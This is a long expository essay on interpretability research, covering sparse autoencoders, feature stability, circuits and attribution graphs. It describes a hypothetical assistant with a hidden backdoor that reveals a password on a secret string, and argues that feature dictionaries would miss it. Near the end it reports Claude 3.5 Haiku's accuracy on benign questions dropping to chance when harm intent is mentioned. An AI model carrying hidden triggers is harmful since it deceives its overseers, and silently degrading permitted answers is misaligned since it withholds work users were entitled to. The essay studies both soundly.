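When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when such features exist.

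In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, to compare ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. In one restricted version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

An AI model that used the labels to predict when features would be active was right 88% of the time for the version with limited movement, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder. The researchers also tested whether they could use the features to edit one fact without disturbing others, for example to make the language model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The version with limited movement did as well as the ordinary one or better on this test.

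This is less damaging than it may sound, because a direction can move a lot and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. One that starts perpendicular to a real feature can end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it. When the directions were fixed, results were clearly worse. The share of variance explained fell from 85% to 58% in one design, and the score for editing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6 in another. But even these results are good for directions that were not learned from the model. Korznikov and colleagues presented their findings as a criticism of the standard tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

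### Whether two training runs find the same features

If features are the model's own variables, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting values should find the same features. Early impressions fit this prediction. In the discussion of the drawing model, one participant recalled an average similarity above 0.95 between the sets of features that such autoencoders learned.

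Later work found much less agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeatedly trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same data from a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

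In a larger experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. It counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the models and dictionary sizes differed.

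Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features but in only 11% of those for stable features, whose labels more often described phrases or broader topics.

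The unstable features changed direction from run to run, but they were not just noise, because as a group they stayed within much the same part of the activation space. Many different pairs of directions can describe the same plane, so an autoencoder may find the right plane but divide it arbitrarily, using different directions in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen, using activations they built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing in another run.

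Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which the label scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had accurate labels, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Checking whether a feature reappears across runs is therefore a useful test, but it would not reveal the mistake about giraffes. If the activations for giraffes form a distinct cluster, every run may find a giraffe feature, whether or not the model uses one.

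The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstructions were only modestly worse than the reference. But in one design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched a feature in the reference version. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%.

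Looser matches could be misleading. In one pair, the label for the smaller run's feature described medical topics, particularly cancer, while its counterpart's label described mathematical expressions and code. Two dictionaries can therefore perform similarly but give people different vocabularies for describing the same model.

### From labels to effects

A label can also be misleading when the feature is stable, because most labels describe the texts that activate a feature, not what it does once it is active.

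*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies the effects of features directly from the weights, without example texts. Each feature has one direction that determines when it becomes active and another that it adds to the activation. Multiplying the second direction by the model's final matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Multiplying it by the matrices of the next attention layer shows how the feature changes which positions that layer attends to.

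Liu and Deng found that, averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". The exact share depends on their thresholds, but the pattern across layers was fairly robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers promoted such a group, while over half of those in the last layer did. Many early features instead had a clear connection to the tokens that activate them. The same kind of label may therefore describe the tokens that activate a feature in an early layer and the tokens that a feature promotes in a late one.

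Other features had strong effects on attention. Some made a position attend to positions with a narrow set of other features, and some made later positions attend to the position they were on. A feature can do this without being clearly connected to any token. To check these findings, Liu and Deng ablated such features and compared the effect with that of ablating other features of similar size at the same position. The median effect on the predicted attention head was at least 43 times as large as in the comparison for features that direct a position's attention, and at least 9 times as large for features that attract attention.

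This is good evidence that text-based labels leave out part of what many features do. However, the method covers only direct effects on the output and on the next attention layer, so a feature with neither effect may still influence a feedforward block or a later layer.

The simplest features to label are those tied to a single token and its close variants. They allow a cleaner test because there is little doubt about the right label. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated these features in each layer of several models and measured the change in the model's score for the token. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer with one set of autoencoders, the score fell significantly more than when they ablated comparable features.

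The model usually uses these features, and in roughly the way their labels suggest, but many of the effects were small. Only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the token's score by more than 0.1, a change that alters its odds by about a tenth, compared with 58% of features for numbers. Removing a feature from an early layer mainly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing one from a late layer mainly changed the output.

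The effect also depended on who had trained the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues compared two public sets of autoencoders for the same Gemma models, matching features that represented the same token. Removing a feature from one set disrupted later layers more than removing its counterpart from the other. In a third set, built for Llama models, other features seemed to compensate for nearly every removal. After 96–98% of removals, the token's rank among the model's predictions was at most twice its earlier value. The contrast with Llama may partly reflect differences between the models, but the difference within Gemma is harder to explain away because the model and the token were the same and only the autoencoder differed.

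An inactive feature can also mislead people. Anthropic found in 2024 that features were not always active in texts about their supposed concepts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes one known cause, called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Sparse training discourages both from being active at once, so the general feature may come to respond to every woman's name except "Lily". People who looked only at the texts that activate it would still label it "women's names", and if they used it to detect women's names, they would miss every Lily. Similarly, a feature labeled "deception" would miss any kinds of deception it had lost to narrower features.

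### Whether a feature has meaning on its own

Grindrod mainly discusses holism, the philosophical view that an expression has its meaning partly because of its relations to other expressions. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together in activation space. Dictionaries of features suggest an alternative, in which the meaning of "king" consists of simpler parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

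The obvious argument for the alternative is that an autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding features together. Grindrod replies with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, so the same column can help rebuild many different words. The column is part of each printed word but not part of its meaning.

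Grindrod also looks at actual features. In one dictionary from Bricken and colleagues, four features account for most of the activation at the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words that end in "-ing", one to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs connected with the body. They fit the passage well, but the first contributes the most, and "grow" is hardly a simpler part of the meaning of "growing". Features from a Gemma dictionary include one for references to roofs and one for the keyword "namespace" in code, which are too specific to be basic building blocks of meaning. A dictionary with tens of millions of features also has many more entries than English has words.

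He concludes that features are units of meaning alongside words, in the same network of similarities, and not a more basic level beneath them. Giving each feature a separate label suggests the opposite view, atomism, which holds that each unit would keep its meaning whatever happened to the others. His view has an unsolved difficulty. Between any two directions there is a third, so the network would have infinitely many members unless only some directions count as meaningful. He thinks it likely that only some do, since nobody would expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

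This argument is about what words mean, and it doesn't show that labels are useless for predicting what a model will do. The relations Grindrod has in mind are relations of similarity. Smith argued for a different kind of dependence, in which a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Features with similar directions can become active under different conditions, and the same feature can affect later layers differently depending on what else is active. This second kind of dependence matters more for verification. Smith had seen a small example of it in Pythia models, where some features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when he studied them within a particular circuit, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific.

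## How the same features can serve different computations

Even if every feature in a dictionary were a variable the model uses and every label were correct, researchers would still have to find out how the features combine.

An assistant might have two features, "asks for the password" and "is an administrator", and reveal the password when a certain output is on. That output could turn on when both features are active (AND), when at least one is active (OR), or when "asks for the password" is active, regardless of the other feature.

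| Asks for the password | Is an administrator | AND | OR | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | off | off | off |
| yes | yes | on | on | on |
| yes | no | off | on | on |
| no | yes | off | on | off |

If only administrators ask for the password, and they never talk about anything else, the data contain only the top two rows, where all three assistants behave identically. If a stranger later asks for the password, the AND assistant keeps it secret, and the other two reveal it.

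The assistants can differ by a single number. Suppose the output turns on when the two features add up to more than a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 gives AND, and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. If the threshold stays at 0.5 and the administrator feature's weight is set to zero, the output depends only on the request. The features and their labels are the same in all three cases.

The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features that can each be on or off have about a million combinations, and each combination missing from the data doubles the number of rules that fit the data. Researchers can create some of the missing combinations by ablation. If they switch off the administrator feature when both features are on, they can fill in the stranger's row without an input from a stranger. Two such tests complete the password table, but ablating twenty features one at a time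 covers only twenty of the million combinations.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-studied real case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The model eventually added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

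They found that the network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). It uses five such circles, which differ in w, the angle between one number and the next. These circular features pass the usual tests. Removing all five reduced the network to guessing, while removing the components for all other values of w slightly improved its performance.

To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, it does so with two identities from trigonometry:

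cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each of the five circles, the network then computes a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c, which is highest when c is correct, and adds up the five scores. A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. The clock has to multiply features of a by features of b, and a transformer can use attention for that. They therefore trained one ordinary transformer and one whose attention was fixed, this time modulo 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention seemed to use a different algorithm, which they named the pizza. For a single circle, the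 two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

An ordinary clock face, where w is 30 degrees, shows the difference. To add 3 and 5, the clock algorithm adds their angles, 90 and 150 degrees, and gets 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between 3 o'clock and 5 o'clock, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 4 o'clock. Doubling that point's angle, 120 degrees, also gives 8 o'clock. The correct answer scores 1 with the clock algorithm and 0.87 with the pizza algorithm.

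For 1 + 7, the answer is again 8, and the clock again gives it a score of 1. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the center of the circle, which has no direction. The pizza therefore gives every answer a score of zero and can't distinguish this sum from 2 + 8, whose halfway point is also the center although the answer is 10.

A network can work around this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network got 33% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91% with three circles.

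Two measurements distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. The first compares the effect of slightly changing the embedding of a with the effect of making the same change to the embedding of b. The pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two embeddings, so the effects should match, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. The second measurement runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the correct answer's score doesn't depend on the distance between a and b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

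Zhong and colleagues also compared the formulas directly. On single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula accounted for 75%. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have accepted it as a rough but adequate description.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later argued that both algorithms are versions of one method. The method is related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and only the correct answer is in every group. McCracken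 and colleagues accept that networks can carry out this method with different low-level circuits.

For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and examined those Zhong and colleagues had published. In the published clock network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc as in the pizza network. They concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. They also found that neither of the two measurements always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention, although the comparison of effects differed strongly between the two groups on average.

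Researchers have not all accepted this. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the clock algorithm.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the clock and the pizza are a weaker example of two computations built on the same features than they first seemed. But the dispute still supports the distinction between features and computation. The researchers involved all agree that the networks place numbers on circles, but they have disagreed for years about what a one-layer network does next, even though they could inspect all its weights and try every possible input.

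### Months in a language model

People who know a model's features can even guess the wrong computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "Which month comes six months after August?" Earlier work had found that the model represents months on a circle. Anyone who also knew about the clock networks would naturally, but wrongly, guess that the model moves six steps around this circle.

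To answer a month question that involves 6 and 8, the model adds them to get 14, as it would in any other sum, and converts 14 into February in later layers. To show this, the researchers took the part of the activation that carries the result of a month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer could produce different numbers, which would not happen if the model were moving around a circle of twelve months. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave 3 for one and 15 for the other.

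The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They work with circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12.

This account also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved the results of such failed questions into addition problems, they found the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. The circle of months gives no reason to expect this kind of error. The account is still incomplete. The researchers had to make the decimal-circle features ten times as strong as usual to steer the answers, which suggests that other parts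 of the model also affect the result.

### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts. A list of active features that included "dog", "man" and "biting" would fit both sentences equally well, even though they describe different events. To tell them apart, a model has to bind each participant to its role.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, argue that besides finding features, we also need to understand how networks combine them to represent relationships. Adding the features can't be enough, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. If the dog is (1, 0) and the man is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) for both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

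Wattenberg and Viégas suggest transforming each feature according to its role before adding the features together. For example, a model could write the biter into the first two of four entries and the victim into the last two. "The dog bit the man" would become (1, 0, 0, 1), and "the man bit the dog" would become (0, 1, 1, 0). A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would probably find two features for dogs, one for each role. They call such duplicates "echo" features.

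With accurate labels, these two features would show who bit whom, so a feature dictionary can sometimes capture binding. But both would be active in texts about dogs, and an AI model labeling them from such texts could easily call both "dogs". Someone who wanted to steer the language model would also have to work out which feature mattered for the behavior in question.

Experiments suggest that language models often tag words to track which ones belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. In LLaMA-30B, the activation at each name or country was roughly the sum of a vector representing the word and a second vector, called a binding ID, marking which pair the word belonged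 to.

To test this, they swapped the binding IDs of the two countries and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the binding IDs of the two names, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding and subtracting random vectors had almost no effect. The model represented the same people and countries throughout, but its answers depended on the binding IDs.

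A binding ID is a direction, so a dictionary could contain it. Its label would have to be something like "belongs to the first pair", which explains nothing unless the reader knows that the model answers by matching binding IDs. Like the loop counter in Smith's argument, a binding ID has no meaning outside its computation.

Later studies used the same kind of text with more pairs and got more complicated results. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) compared three ways a model might find the answer. It might find the right pair by its position in the list, which was the usual view. It might look up the word in the question and take whatever is bound to it, which they call the lexical mechanism. Or it might already have a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism. On ordinary text all three give the same answer, so researchers can't distinguish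 them from the output.

The researchers therefore constructed pairs of texts for which each mechanism would give a different answer. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation from the end of the second text to the end of the first. If the activation carries a position, it points to the second pair, and the answer should be "jam". If it carries the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to the answer, the answer should be "pie". If it carries none of these, the answer should still be "tea".

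Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters used a mixture of all three mechanisms. When the list had twenty groups of words, position largely determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the behavior of the most closely examined model, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

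*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that binding uses a small region of activation space, with two to five dimensions, divided into cells. Each cell stands for one combination of an entity and a relation. Moving an activation from one cell to another changes which attribute the model retrieves.

Binding may also be missing from the part of an activation that is easiest to read. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method, reads from an activation the words the model is disposed to output. The part it reads accounts for only 6–7% of the variance in activations, but swapping concepts there strongly changes the output. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether this part also determines who has which role, and found no causal effect on how the models assigned roles. In two of the three models, changing the same directions did have a narrow effect on the model's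 output about roles. The experiment's controls responded when an effect was present, so the negative result is probably not due to an insensitive test. Someone using only this method could learn which concepts a model represented without learning how it had connected them.

### A curve instead of a list

Some computations are hard to describe using separate features, even when the features are correct. In a 2024 note published by Anthropic, Olah suggested that some features are best understood as continuous curves or surfaces, called feature manifolds. For example, a model might represent midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

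*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues one has to predict where each line will end. This is difficult because tokens vary in length and the input doesn't include their character counts. In the paper's main example, lines can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space and a period it needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and Claude correctly starts a new line.

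The researchers found ten features that track how many characters the line has so far. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and so on. Together the features trace a twisting curve that lies mostly within six dimensions, and each count from 1 to 150 is a point along it. When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count, Claude changed its prediction of where to break the line.

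A second, similar curve represents the width of the lines. To detect that a line is almost full, Claude has to compare the two curves, and certain attention heads do this by rotating one relative to the other. In a simplified version with a circle, the model represents a count i by an arrow at angle iθ and a width k by an arrow at angle kθ. The similarity of the two arrows is cos((i − k)θ), which is highest when the line is already full. If a head first rotates the count's arrow by 5θ, the similarity becomes cos((i + 5 − k)θ), which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line's width.

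One such head is not precise enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Claude uses several heads with different rotations, and their combined output distinguishes the two cases. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary then mostly separates the cases where the next word fits from those where Claude should end the line.

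One could describe the same computation by listing how strongly each head connects every character-count feature with every line-width feature. Gurnee and colleagues consider this description true but needlessly complicated, and call the extra difficulty a "complexity tax". Describing the computation as a rotation replaces the list with one rule. It also let them correctly predict, after finding one of these heads, that there would have to be others.

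Features were still essential to the discovery. The researchers first tried to work without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the character count and the line width were separate variables. A linear classifier would also have misled them, because it could predict the character count almost perfectly, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction. Their experience supports the optimists' view that finding features makes it easier to begin reading a computation.

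But labels did not reveal the computation. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on artificial texts with known line widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar features in open models and reports that automatic labels often miss the features' role in counting. The geometric description also took a lot of work and may not be available for every behavior. Researchers can measure a character count and vary it at will, but few people would know how to arrange every kind of flattery along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word.

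### What reading every layer can settle

Someone who thinks that features are enough could object that the password example is unfair because it has only two features and one output. A large model has dozens of layers, and researchers can read the features at every layer over millions of inputs. These features can include intermediate results. If an assistant first checks that an administrator is asking, a middle layer may have a feature for that. In Llama, researchers can find the sum of 14 at the right layer before it becomes February. Each new layer and each new kind of input rules out some of the computations that would otherwise fit.

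This objection is largely right about inputs that researchers have observed, and it can be decisive when they can observe every possible input. Addition modulo 59, for example, has only 3,481 pairs of numbers to check. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran all the possible inputs through the feedforward block to confirm that it doubles the angle, a step in the pizza algorithm, but didn't explain how its neurons do so. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens, so researchers have to assume that the inputs they haven't tried resemble those they have.

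That assumption can fail on ordinary text. The view that models find bound words by position had good support in lists of two or three groups, but it accounted for little in the middle of a list of twenty. Similarly, the account of line counting was accurate for prose, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the same heads have a second role that is rarely visible there. In records of changes to computer code, where the string "@@" marks the start of a section, some of these heads attend to it instead of the previous line break. Inserting "@@" into the sentence about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, disrupted Claude's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

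In a worse case, the AND assistant also reveals the password to anyone who types a certain secret string. If the string never occurs in the data, the part of the model that detects it never becomes active, and a dictionary trained on activations from that data will have no feature for it. The features would be identical to those of an assistant without the secret rule, at every layer and on every observed input.

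Preferring the simplest computation that fits the evidence would exclude the secret string, but it would not help people choose between AND, OR and the request alone, which are about equally simple. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the simplest rule. Researchers can intervene to create combinations that the data lack, but they have to guess which combinations matter.

The secret rule would still be in the weights, so tracing the connections between features could reveal things that observing the features alone cannot. However, researchers have found that the same evidence can sometimes fit more than one circuit.

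## Tracing how features act on one another

One way to trace a computation through features is to treat them as parts of the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with Pythia-70m in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained sparse autoencoders on its residual stream and on the outputs of its attention layers and feedforward blocks. They wrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The error terms accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Because the sum is exact, the model behaves as before, and researchers can change one term at a time.

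To find the features behind a behavior, they take two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score m, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first input but give one feature the value it has on the second. The change in m is the feature's effect. Testing every feature this way would be slow, so they estimate the effects from gradients:

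effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the feature) × (second value − first value)

If the slope is 0.5 and the feature goes from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 1.5. The researchers keep the features and error terms with large effects, estimate the links between them in a similar way, and call the result a sparse feature circuit. On the task of choosing the right verb form, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because a single error term can contain a lot of information that nobody can read.

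### Removing a cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used such a circuit to correct a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so, as with the password example, the data could not show whether the classifier had learned to identify profession or gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender much more often than their profession.

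The circuit behind the classifier's answers contained 67 features. The researchers read texts that activated each feature, looked at which tokens it affected, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women. They ablated these 55 and, in another version of the experiment, also retrained the classifier on the original data.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
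|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups in the last column are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers repaired it without any labeled biographies of female professors or male nurses. They could not do the same with neurons, because they could interpret essentially none of the relevant ones.

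This result is good evidence that readable features can be useful. The circuit mainly narrowed the search to 67 features, which people then judged one at a time. They didn't need to know how the features combined, because any use of gender was unwanted.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing longer chains of steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The effect of one feature on another through a feedforward block therefore depends on the state of all those neurons, which changes with the input.

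A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the block. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the block's input and predicts the block's output. Each feature reads one direction of the input and writes another to the output. Suppose one feature writes (2, 1) and a later feature reads (0.5, −0.2). The direct weight between them is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8, and it is the same for every input. Researchers call this a virtual weight because it appears nowhere in the original model.

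*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of the feedforward block at that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent something the model builds up over several layers. Olah had listed this kind of buildup among his five hurdles. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

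Replacing all the feedforward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, partly because errors in one layer affect the next. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local version. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original blocks' output, and they fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values in the original model. The local version then gives exactly the original output. Because this match is guaranteed by construction, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

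An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. The strength of an edge is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight from source to target. Since attention is fixed, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edge strengths.

For example, suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.2 from an error term, for a total of 3. If the feature becomes active only at 2.5 or above, both of the other features are necessary, so they combine as an AND on this prompt, which a list of the three active features would not show.

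Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of behavior the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so people group those that play similar roles. For example, the 18-layer test model formed an acronym from a name that included "Digital". People could group three features for different uses of that word, because only its first letter mattered for the acronym.

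The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in that model, often setting them to the negative of their usual values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model answered "Austin" when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have worked out the state first or recalled a direct association between the two cities.

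The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then promoted "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude named something other than a capital.

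They also ran a similar prompt about Oakland, found its California features, and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. Claude then answered "Sacramento". In the earlier Kobe Bryant example, researchers had measured how much each feature mattered for the answer. Here they could also identify which features acted on which others, and correctly predict the result of replacing some of them.

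The second example is about planning rhymes. Claude had to write a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This suggests that Claude planned the rhyme in advance instead of looking for one only at the end of the line.

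The interventions made it unlikely that the "rabbit" feature was active merely because the first line mentions a carrot. Suppressing the feature led Claude to write toward "habit" instead, and changed words earlier in the line. Steering toward "green" made Claude end the line with that word, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break. When they injected words in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The graph for the word "like" also showed the "rabbit" features influencing it through features for comparisons. On a very small scale, Claude was choosing words because they led to a particular ending.

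Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even on those prompts, the examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What fixed attention leaves out

The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues tried the method on the text about Aunt Sally, the graph linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" and left out how the induction head had found the earlier one. They had the same problem when Claude answered a question with three options for the year World War II ended. The graph traced Claude's answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but didn't show how Claude picked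 1945.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of the internal workings of attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions the researchers gave it. When they added a statement that the user planned to use the answer for harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so Claude was not reliably picking the wrong answer.

A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. A "refuse and redirect" feature was also active. In ordinary text, it responds when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against this feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The features' names and the steering result suggest that Claude may still represent which answer is right, and that the refusal feature may block it, either by acting on the "correct answer" feature or by switching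 the answer at the end.

The researchers examined the attention heads that normally fetch the answer. A head's attention score for an earlier position depends on the activations at that position and at the current one. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, so researchers can measure each pair's contribution.

These heads often attended to the wrong option when the harmful statement was present. The mistake had therefore already happened before the end, which ruled out a switch there. The refusal feature also barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature, but it did interact with "harm detection" features on the answer options, lowering attention to those options. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

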